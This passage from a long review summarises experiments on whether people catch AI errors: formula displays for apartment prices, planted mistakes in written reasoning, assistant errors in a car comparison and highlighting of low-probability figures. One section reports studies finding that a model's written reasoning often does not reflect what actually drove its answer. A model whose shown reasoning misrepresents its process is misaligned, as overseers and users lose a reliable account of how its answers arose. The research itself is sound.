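The evidence is weaker for the real apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. Seeing the formula made no significant difference on the main measure, which was how far people's estimates were from the model's price. But people who saw a formula gave estimates further from the actual sale price. The two results may differ because the main measure treats an estimate above the model's price the same as one equally far below it.

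People might have been reluctant to question the model because they were unfamiliar with New York prices. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the American median. The model now priced the three-bathroom apartment at $150,000, and people with the two-fact formula estimated $146,000 on average. The formula groups again stayed closer to the model's wrong price, by about $6,700, or 4.5% of that price. For the two-bathroom apartment, the formula groups again did not differ significantly on the main measure and again did worse when their estimates were compared with the actual price.

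### Making an estimate before seeing the model

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's price for each, and gave a final answer.

This time, people who could see the formula corrected the wrong prices about as well as people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that they also did better than the formula groups in the first two experiments. But the experiments differed in more than the order of steps. In this one, participants also practised on three apartments instead of ten and no longer guessed the model's predictions. To learn whether the first estimate made the difference, researchers would have to assign people at random to make one or skip it.

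Making an estimate first could also lead people to stick with it when the model is right. On ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to follow it. An assistant that asks for the user's estimate first might therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

In a small trial run, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those shown the two-fact formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's prices, even before seeing them. The researchers suspect that they had learned the formula's amounts per bathroom and per square foot. If so, once users have learned an assistant's formula, their own estimates are no longer an independent check on it.

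### Pointing out the unusual apartment

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-fact model, either with its formula displayed or as a black box. They did not guess its predictions. Near the end, they saw the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For half the participants, each of these apartments came with a red note pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, followed by a request to take it into account.

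Without the note, people who saw the formula were again closer to the model's wrong prices than people who didn't. With the note, both groups moved further from those prices, and the difference between the groups disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the test results suggest that nearly half of it may have remained.

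The note appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have marked down an unusual apartment that the model had priced correctly. If they would, the note works partly like the stern warning in the made-up example, which made a reader reject both right and wrong answers.

An assistant would also need a way to identify unusual cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this. It could check whether the data behind the formula include many small apartments with three bathrooms, and it wouldn't need the correct price of the apartment in question.

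Users may need more than a warning. *MUSE* (2026), a small study of people using AI to analyse data, found that participants were more inclined to act on warnings that came with a fix. They more often left warnings unresolved when these required knowledge of the subject. For the three-bathroom apartment, an assistant could add that a similar apartment with one bathroom sold for $849,000, which gives the user a price to adjust towards.

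### Did the formula overload people?

The researchers attribute this to information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, people may not have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. If so, the note would have helped by drawing their attention to it, and so would studying each apartment before any formula appeared, as people did in the third experiment.

To support this, the researchers reexamined the data from the first two experiments. People who saw the eight-fact formula, the fullest display, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they also followed its prices least and made the least accurate estimates. But the researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the results, and the differences in accuracy were small, at most about $16,000 on an average price of $1.2 million in the first experiment.

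The results for the three-bathroom apartment fit the explanation less well. If a crowded screen hid the bathrooms, people who saw the eight-fact formula should have given estimates closest to the wrong price. But in both experiments, the group that saw the two-fact formula had the average estimate closest to it.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind, could explain that. People who saw the two-fact formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, and they could still see this guess when they gave their own estimate. People with a black box guessed a lower prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's prediction.

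People may instead have learned from the formula that a bathroom is worth $350,000, as the trial run suggests. They may have noticed all three bathrooms and thought them valuable. This would also explain why the simpler formula did more harm, since two amounts are easier to remember than eight.

The apartment experiments give little support for another possibility, that people find a price more convincing when they can see where it comes from. In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-fact formula were more confident in the model than those given the eight-fact black box, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second, the difference was not significant.

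A later experiment makes persuasion more plausible. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 people to judge whether eight law graduates would pass the bar exam, with predictions from a deliberately unfair model that predicted Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a little background on the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. All the details were correct, but none revealed the model's rule.

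People who saw everything followed 89.3% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Their agreement with all its predictions rose by about as much, from 69.5% to 82.6%. The extra details made people more willing to agree without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones. Correll and colleagues can't say whether the details reassured people or tired them out, so overload could also explain the result.

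The note in the fourth apartment experiment doesn't show why people accepted the price. It would help people who had overlooked the bathrooms, but its instruction to reconsider the price could also weaken an anchor, a learned rule or misplaced trust. The researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. Even asking afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would have helped separate people who missed them from people who saw them and accepted the price anyway.

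People can also read a questionable step and accept it because they don't think of an alternative. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users checked an AI system's plan for increasing sales. The system had considered only spending levels the company had tried before, although spending more on advertising than ever was an obvious option. No participant noticed this restriction. The researchers suggest that it was buried in a paragraph or that participants didn't think of an alternative. A shorter display would only make the restriction easier to find.

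### Later tests of visible models

Nobody seems to have repeated the apartment experiments directly. In the closest later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. About half saw graphs of how the weather, the time and other facts changed the model's prediction. Their average error was 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for people without the graphs, and 64% of them chose to use the model, compared with 60%. Neither difference was significant.

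This neither confirms nor contradicts the apartment results. The researchers planted no large error for people to catch, and participants may have paid little attention to graphs shown before the task. The study was also too small to reliably detect a slight benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that doing so would have required about 1,300 people.

Some of the same researchers then deliberately trained a model on too little data, so that its graphs contained implausible patterns, such as more rentals in strong wind (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*). All 42 participants saw the graphs, had either a chatbot or a set of written answers to help interpret them, and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model went badly wrong,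 they chose the correct answer from six options about 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

These people learned something about the model's weaknesses, but the graphs may not be the reason. The researchers had warned them that the model was imperfect, the feedback showed them where it failed, and they already knew something about cycling in bad weather. The study had no group that got the same practice without graphs, so it can't separate these influences.

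### Errors in the rule and errors in the case

A graph that shows more cycling in strong wind looks wrong as soon as someone reads it. The unfair bar-exam model would have been just as easy to catch if participants had seen its rule, that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The apartment formula is harder to fault because $350,000 per bathroom gives reasonable prices for most apartments. To spot an error, a reader has to look beyond the formula and notice what is strange about the apartment.

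The same can happen with a risk estimate. Suppose an assistant estimates a woman's chance of breaking a bone as 5%, plus 4 percentage points for every fall in the past year (an invented formula). She fell ten times while learning to skate, so it tells her 45%. The calculation is easy to follow, but the formula is based on people who fell while walking at home. She can catch the error only if she realises that her falls were different. She would have a better chance if, as well as showing the formula, the assistant asked how she fell or pointed out that most people in the data had far fewer falls.

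The apartment experiments don't show that assistants should hide their calculations. Participants saw the same general formula for one apartment after another, whereas an assistant usually works through a single question. The assistant can write "three bathrooms: $1,050,000" on its own line, which makes the odd part of the price much easier to see than "$350,000 per bathroom" does. Unlike the apartment formula, an assistant's steps can also contain faulty reasoning or arithmetic, and readers can't find those mistakes if the steps are hidden.

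## Written-out reasoning with planted errors

Readers who can see an assistant's steps still overlook many of the mistakes in them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in written reasoning and asked 800 American online workers whether it contained a factual or logical error. Each person saw an image and a short description of a social situation, then an AI model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. After answering the question about errors, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

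The researchers started with reasoning they had checked and found sound, and left some of it unchanged. In the rest, they deleted a step the verdict depended on, changed a step to contradict an earlier one, or added a detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
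| Step deleted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors in sound reasoning, so some of those who correctly reported an error in flawed reasoning were probably lucky. Deleting a step raised the rate of error reports by 24 percentage points, while adding a contradiction raised it by 54 and inventing a detail by 51. People answered only yes or no and didn't have to point to the mistake. The question also prompted them to look for errors, which an assistant's users may not think to do.

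A deleted step does not always matter, because readers can sometimes fill the gap correctly. Park and colleagues point out that people may have found some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. But when six AI models wrote reasoning for 200 such situations, omissions were the most common error, according to an AI judge. Two people mostly confirmed the judge's labels.

### Agreement with the answer

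People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82), even when the reasoning was flawed. People who noticed an error trusted it less, but that link was weaker (−0.45). Among those who read flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they didn't, which is close to the 3.23 average for sound reasoning. When a step had been deleted, 27.5% of people missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5% for a contradiction and 13.0% for an invented detail.

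These correlations can't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully, but the researchers also varied the verdicts, which gives better evidence. For each situation, some people saw the verdict that matched most annotators' judgement, and others saw the opposite one. With the matching verdict, 4% of people reported an error in sound reasoning and 31% reported one in reasoning with a deleted step. With the opposite verdict, 27% and 48% did. Like the stern warning in the made-up example, an unwelcome verdict made people more suspicious of both sound and flawed reasoning, but no better at telling them apart. The surprising but correct 8% in the mammography problem could make people suspicious in the same way.

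People also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded certain: 40.5% reported one when it used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words like "might". These percentages seem to include people who read correct reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed with the wording.

### A wrong sum, a wrong premise and a missing step

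Readers can recalculate a probability, unlike a moral verdict. Suppose a leaflet reports that of 100 patients who took a drug, 20 had a headache and 10 had nausea, including 5 who had both. A user asks an assistant how likely the drug is to cause at least one of these side effects.

| Version | Steps in the assistant's answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 had a headache and 10 had nausea. 5 had both, so count them only once: 20 + 10 − 5 = 25. | 25% |
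| Wrong sum | 20 had a headache and 10 had nausea. 5 had both, so count them only once: 20 + 10 − 5 = 35. | 35% |
| Wrong premise | 20 had a headache and 10 had nausea. 1 had both, so count that patient only once: 20 + 10 − 1 = 29. | 29% |
| Missing step | 20 had a headache and 10 had nausea: 20 + 10 = 30. | 30% |

The user can find the wrong sum just by redoing it. The wrong premise is harder to catch, but the user can compare a particular number, the 1, with the leaflet. When a step is missing, both counts match the leaflet and 20 + 10 is 30. The user has to wonder whether the same patient could have had both side effects, and nothing in the answer prompts that question. The faulty answer is also shorter and tidier than the correct one. The reasoning behind the wrong "80%" in the mammography problem skips a step in the same way.

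An assistant could expose such a gap by stating its assumptions, as in "this assumes that no patient had both". A little evidence supports this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think critically about AI-written plans and drafts, some of them flawed. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that did an exercise about assumptions and highest in the group that considered "what if" questions. Only these two groups differed significantly, so the experiment shows only that the assumptions exercise worked better than the "what if" exercise.

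AI systems also have trouble with missing steps. Park and colleagues gave the altered reasoning to six models, which caught 30% to 68% of the deletions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Detection depended heavily on the instructions. An AI checker caught 31% of the deletions when given a general request to find errors and 79% when given a list of error types, while its false alarms stayed at 20%. When asked specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged about half of the sound reasoning. A list of error types might help people too, but the researchers did not test that.

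Missing steps can also go unnoticed in spreadsheets. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a small spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best model found all 12, but others overlooked profit formulas that left out fixed costs. Newer models would probably do better. We lack a comparable test of people checking spreadsheets made by an AI assistant.

### Layouts for checking arithmetic

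A careful layout of the steps may help people find mistakes in arithmetic, even though seeing a formula didn't help them catch the wrong apartment prices. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 American university students ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted mistake, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a wrong formula or a missing step.

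Some students read the solution as ordinary text. Others saw the same steps as short blocks of text, lines resembling computer code, or a diagram. These three layouts put the problem and a list of its quantities on the left and the solution on the right, and showed each quantity in its own colour throughout.

Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text, 80.6% with blocks, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with a diagram. But anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so these scores don't show whether students detected errors or were just generally suspicious. The students also had to name the faulty step, which they couldn't do through suspicion alone. They named it correctly 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 79.3% to 85.2% with the other layouts.

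This is good evidence that layout matters, but it doesn't show which feature helped, because the researchers changed several at once. The article also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, location of errors and speed, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The separate comparisons of each layout with ordinary text differ from one another, and they support the benefit for accuracy and location.

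For the drug's side effects, an assistant could use a similar layout:

- Inputs: 20 patients with a headache, 10 with nausea, 5 with both
- Formula: headache + nausea − both
- Result: 25 of 100 patients

But if the assistant forgot the overlap, it would probably leave "both" out of the inputs as well as the formula, and the layout would look just as complete. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between layouts for any single type of error, including missing steps, although they had far less data on each type than in the whole experiment.

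Adding structure to written-out reasoning does not always help people find errors in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of presenting a model's reasoning with 50 people. Some of the reasoning contained planted errors, either wrong sums or wrong premises, and the rest was correct. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they found and located errors better in plain step-by-step text. They also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

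The two experiments may disagree because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps and put the inputs beside them, whereas a plan gives people more to read. An assistant should therefore list the inputs and keep the steps short to make its calculations easy to check. *HoT* (2025) reports that people checked answers in nearly 25% less time when highlighting linked the steps to facts in the question, but faster checking doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors.

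### Steps compared with a bare answer

Showing the steps may make little difference to people who can solve a problem themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test to judge answers to competition-level problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. That is a difference of 4 judgements out of 152, since each student made eight in each condition.

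Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that people would struggle to check. Their 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from a hard Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often each group of 25 accepted them (the last column is worked out from the published accuracy):

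| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an explanation defending it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this better for the explanations that defended the answer than for the full reasoning. The full reasoning mostly raised acceptance of right answers, which is useful, but did not help people reject wrong ones. The arguments for and against improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones by 6 or 7 percentage points, and the summary improved both by less. Each group was so small that even these differences could be partly due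 to chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning did significantly increase over-reliance.

Arguments against an answer give the reader information that a one-sided explanation leaves out. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea with AI raters instead of people. Rewriting solutions as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words did not reliably help the raters, and for school maths problems it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The raters improved when a model compared each solution with several other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed. For factual questions, the raters did better when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

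Comparing attempts could also expose a missing step. If one attempt at the side-effects problem gives 30% and another subtracts the 5 patients who had both, the assistant can point out the difference. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. But an assistant may omit the same step in every attempt, and the agreement would then falsely reassure users.

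Such help may become more important as assistants improve. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the raters tended to have more trouble spotting mistakes made by the most accurate models.

### Long reasoning and tools that flag errors

The drug calculation takes a line or two, but some models write more than a hundred steps. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a long example and describe what made this difficult. The users complained that the text was long and repetitive and had no summary. Several could not work out which earlier statements a conclusion relied on, especially when the model went back and corrected itself. Some searched the web to check individual claims.

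The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspect sentences and draws lines to the statements they depend on. It looks up factual claims on the web and translates steps into formal logic so that another program can test whether each conclusion follows. The logic check treats even a small unstated assumption as an error, so it can catch a missing step but also flags harmless shortcuts.

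Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it flagged 80% of the sentences that contained errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with a simple prompt. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5. At those rates, for every 10 faulty sentences, a user would get about 26 flags, of which 8 would be correct and 18 would be false alarms. The tool would miss the other 2 errors. The flags could save a lot of reading in a text of 150 sentences, but they would be little use for a short calculation.

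Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. Nobody did the same tasks without it, so the ratings don't show that it helped people catch more errors.

One of the sixteen used it on a wrong answer about baseball statistics. In an early step, the model had given a figure and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as established fact. A user who saw only the final answer would not have seen that doubt.

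### Did the steps produce the number?

Users may also mistake the steps for a reliable record of how the assistant reached its answer. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead of their models' full reasoning. Even the full reasoning can be a poor guide to what influenced the model.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They had two models solve 15 simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had influenced a later one. They were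 right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular choice was right for about 40% of the questions.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had already given that length, but deleting it made no difference, perhaps because the model could still read the length in the question. Deleting the sentence in which the model proposed to break the problem down did make a difference. The model then began to plan the calculation instead of giving the sprint length, though its final answer didn't necessarily change. The low scores therefore mean that people can't tell from the text what led the model to write each sentence, not that they can't follow its arithmetic.

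In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected a model's final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested in similar words that it might have made a mistake. The first had no effect, but the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

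Only about 2% of a small model's steps clearly changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. AI judges that read the reasoning were poor at finding these steps. On the main set of maths problems, the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training judges for the task helped, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. The researchers did not test whether people could find these steps.

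The written steps mattered even less when the question hinted at an answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint. The hint cut the share of responses with at least one step that made a clear difference to the answer from 58% to 15%, and raised the share giving the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. With the hint, the answer was in most cases in effect fixed before the model wrote its reasons.

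### Checking the steps on their merits

A user can check that 20 + 10 − 5 = 25 without knowing whether the model calculated the 25%, memorized it or guessed it. If the three counts match the leaflet and the user understands why the 5 must be subtracted, the result is right for those patients. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary even if it has no effect on the model's chance of reaching its answer. A reader may still need to check such a step.

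This works only if the steps lead all the way from facts the user can check to the number. Suppose an assistant writes, "You are 68 and have fallen twice, so your risk of a fracture is about 15%." Both facts may be true, but the same sentence could have ended in 10% or 25%. If the user had mentioned a friend whose risk was 15%, the assistant might have repeated that number, and the user couldn't discover this by checking the age and the falls.

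A biased choice of inputs can also mislead, even when every step is correct. Suppose one trial of a drug found side effects in 25% of patients and another found them in 40%, and the user writes, "I've heard it's about 40%." If the assistant uses only the second trial, its calculation can be faultless, and the user couldn't object without knowing about the first. The user could ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning the 40%, and see whether the assistant still picks the second trial.

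## A car comparison built on one wrong figure

An assistant can also calculate correctly from a figure that measures the wrong thing. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant that made this mistake about a car, and about half accepted its answer. In a second experiment, more people avoided the mistake when the assistant coloured doubtful figures red.

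The first experiment took place in spring 2023. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service in a city and needed vehicles that could hold many packages but were easy to park. They saw five pairs of SUVs and chose the one in each pair with the higher ratio:

cargo space with the seats folded down / total length

The researchers recruited 90 American online workers and randomly gave each either an ordinary search engine or an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The assistant treated every question as new and had a hidden instruction to show its work. Participants could make up to ten searches for each pair.

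### The wrong cargo space

The first four pairs came from eight popular SUVs, about which the assistant was usually right. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose this car because the assistant tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomier of the two vehicles look like the smaller one. The figures below are invented but realistic:

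| Vehicle | Cargo space (cubic feet) | Length (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large SUV, seats folded | 90 | 190 | 0.47 |
| Large SUV, rear seats up | 47 | 190 | 0.25 |
| Smaller SUV, seats folded | 63 | 182 | 0.35 |

The assistant's calculations from 47 are correct. The 47 is also a real measurement of the car, but the task asked for a different one. The mistake is like using a correct normal range for men to assess a woman.

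Participants could catch the error only by looking up the cargo space or noticing that it was small for such a large car. A label such as "47 cubic feet with the rear seats up" would make this easier, as long as the label was correct.

### People who accepted the first answer

On the first four pairs, people chose correctly 95% of the time with the assistant and 92% with the search engine. On the fifth pair, 47% chose correctly with the assistant and 93% with the search engine. People took 1.6 minutes per pair with the assistant, compared with 3.4 with the search engine.

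The researchers looked at what each of the 51 people with the assistant had asked about the fifth pair:

| Searches made | Got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car | Got a right answer and chose the right car |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 4 | 6 |
| Four or more | 0 | 11 |

Everyone chose the car that the assistant's answer favoured. Nobody who saw the wrong cargo space asked about it again.

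The 11 people who made four or more searches got only correct answers and had no error to catch, so the table doesn't show that people who search more catch more errors. These 11 people may have asked for each measurement separately, which seems to have been easier for the assistant than the whole comparison.

Most of the 23 people who got a wrong answer from a single search had pasted in the question from the instructions, while the seven who got a right answer tended to reword it. The assistant therefore gave conflicting answers depending on how the same question was worded. Someone who asked only once had no sign of this conflict.

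The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, although more than half of the assistant's users had just received a wrong answer. The assistant's users enjoyed the task more, rating the experience 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the search engine's users.

The search engine often led people to web pages that compared the two cars. These pages usually list cargo space with the seats up and with the seats folded on separate lines, so readers can see that there are two figures.

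The assistant's visible calculation did not prevent the mistake, though the researchers had hoped it might help. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues wrote in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the article, that they at first did not tell the assistant to show its work because they feared that so many numbers would confuse people. They added the instruction after noticing that the calculations helped people spot contradictions and learn what values were normal. They did not test this benefit, and the 2025 version does not mention it.

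The earlier version also suggests comparing the cargo space with a familiar object. Sixteen cubic feet is roughly the capacity of a kitchen fridge, which is clearly too little for a 16-foot-long car with its seats folded, while 47 cubic feet is about three fridges, which sounds plausible.

### Red and green figures

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 120 online workers and gave them three pairs of SUVs to compare. Everyone used the same assistant, now built on GPT-3, an older model. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in red if the model had low confidence in them, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green.

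The colour of each figure depended on the probability the language model gave it. A model writes in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a number, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after "The cargo space is", the model gives "47" a probability of 40% and "89" a probability of 35%, with the rest spread over other tokens. If it then writes "47", the figure turns red, because its probability is below the 50% cut-off. At 80%, it would be green. For a measurement such as 47.2, the researchers used only the probability of the "47", and for one such as 0.248, that of the "248". They had also tried more than two colours, but this worked less well.

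A token's probability is how likely the model was to write that token, not how likely the fact is to be true. If most of the text a model learned from gives a car's cargo space with the seats up, the model might write "47" with a probability of 95%, and the wrong figure would be shown in green. A correct figure could be shown in red just because the model was about as likely to begin with "roughly" as with the number.

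The third pair again included the 4Runner, and the assistant often gave a wrong figure for it in red:

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of searches | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Each use of colour at least doubled the share of people who chose the right car, and both improvements were statistically significant. But more than four in ten people who saw the colours still chose the wrong car. All three groups rated the assistant's reliability at about 4 out of 5, with no significant differences between them.

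### Asking again

Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red figure and asked the assistant again. Spatharioti and colleagues looked separately at people whose first search asked for the whole comparison at once. The assistant's answer was right for the second pair and wrong for the third. Of the 19 people in this group who saw plain text, 2 asked a useful follow-up question about the second pair and 2 about the third. Among those who saw colours, 5 of 24 (21%) did so for the second pair and 15 of 31 (48%) for the third. The colours therefore led people to check more often when there was an error to find, although about half still didn't check.

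People who asked again got better information because the researchers had put the cars' true measurements in the assistant's hidden instructions for every search except the first one about the third pair. That first answer was therefore likely to contain a wrong, low-probability figure, while later answers could draw on the correct one. Outside the experiment, someone who asks the same assistant again may get the same wrong figure.

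The experiment shows what people can do when the red marks fall on incorrect figures and a second answer is reliable, but it doesn't show that token probabilities can identify incorrect figures in ordinary use. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not match accuracy, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the match worse. They also cite an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code, in which highlighting the parts programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts with low token probabilities.

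The colours did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the first two pairs, for which the assistant was mostly right. But most of the correct figures had high probabilities, so people saw few false alarms. If many correct figures had been red, people would have wasted more time on follow-up questions and might have rejected some right answers. Even with few false alarms, both coloured groups took longer than the plain-text group on the third pair, and the group with red and green was also slower on the first two.

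GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. The researchers used GPT-3 in the second experiment only because OpenAI did not then provide token probabilities for its newer models. They also could not connect an assistant to the web, because no tool for doing so was yet available to outside programmers. Today's assistants can often look up a car's dimensions and link to the page, so users can check a red figure without relying on the assistant's next answer. However, an assistant could still copy the wrong figure from a page that lists two cargo measurements.

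### Highlighting when nobody arranges the errors

Highlighting helped people much less in a larger experiment, where the researchers did not make sure that the mistakes were highlighted. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 American online workers and analysed the answers of 397. Each person tried two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and answered again. The LSAT advice was wrong about half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

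There were four groups of about 100 people each. One saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the token's probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth saw advice that didn't state the answer, so people had to infer it.

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. They called the advice helpful if following it would improve that answer. For the jars, the table below counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, which is a weight of advice above 0.5. (The rejection rates are worked out from the published results.)

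| | LSAT: helpful advice rejected | LSAT: unhelpful advice rejected | Jars: helpful advice rejected | Jars: unhelpful advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 34% | 44% | 20% | 39% |
| Reminder to verify | 29% | 56% | 26% | 47% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 62% | 20% | 42% |
| Answer left out | 42% | 63% | 55% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting made people 18 percentage points more likely to reject unhelpful advice, but also 14 points more likely to reject helpful advice. Only the first increase was statistically significant. People became more suspicious overall and, at best, slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

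Highlighting uncertain words made little difference to how many people moved more than halfway towards the advice on the jars, but it made people less likely to adopt an estimate almost exactly. They did so for 30% of the helpful estimates with highlighting, compared with 47% with plain advice. For the unhelpful estimates, the figures were 23% with highlighting and 32% without.

The reminder to verify did better on the LSAT, where people rejected more of the unhelpful advice and slightly less of the helpful advice. It was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice that people followed, but the improvement was not significant for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that comes with every answer. When the advice about the jars left out the answer, people rejected helpful and unhelpful advice equally often,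 as the reader did with the stern warning in the made-up example.

Participants could not ask a follow-up question, and the researchers had asked them not to use outside sources. In the car experiment, people could see from a red figure what to ask about next, but here participants could see from a red word only that something might be wrong, and they had to decide for themselves whether it was.

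One of the estimates for the chickpeas also shows an error that highlighting cannot mark. The advice assumed that the jar was 12 cm high and 7 cm wide, calculated its volume, and divided this by the volume of a chickpea:

461 cm³ / 0.52 cm³ ≈ 887 chickpeas

There were 403 chickpeas. The division is correct, but it doesn't account for the air between them. Advice about the jellybeans subtracted 35% of the jar's volume for air and arrived at 872, close to the true 856. The same correction would have reduced the chickpea estimate to about 576. A program that colours uncertain words can't flag a missing step, because there is no word to colour. It could colour the assumed "12 cm", but people looking at a photograph couldn't measure the jar.

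Highlighting may also have given people false confidence. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlighted advice gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected it than when they chose correctly. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlights did.

### Marks on words, steps or the whole answer

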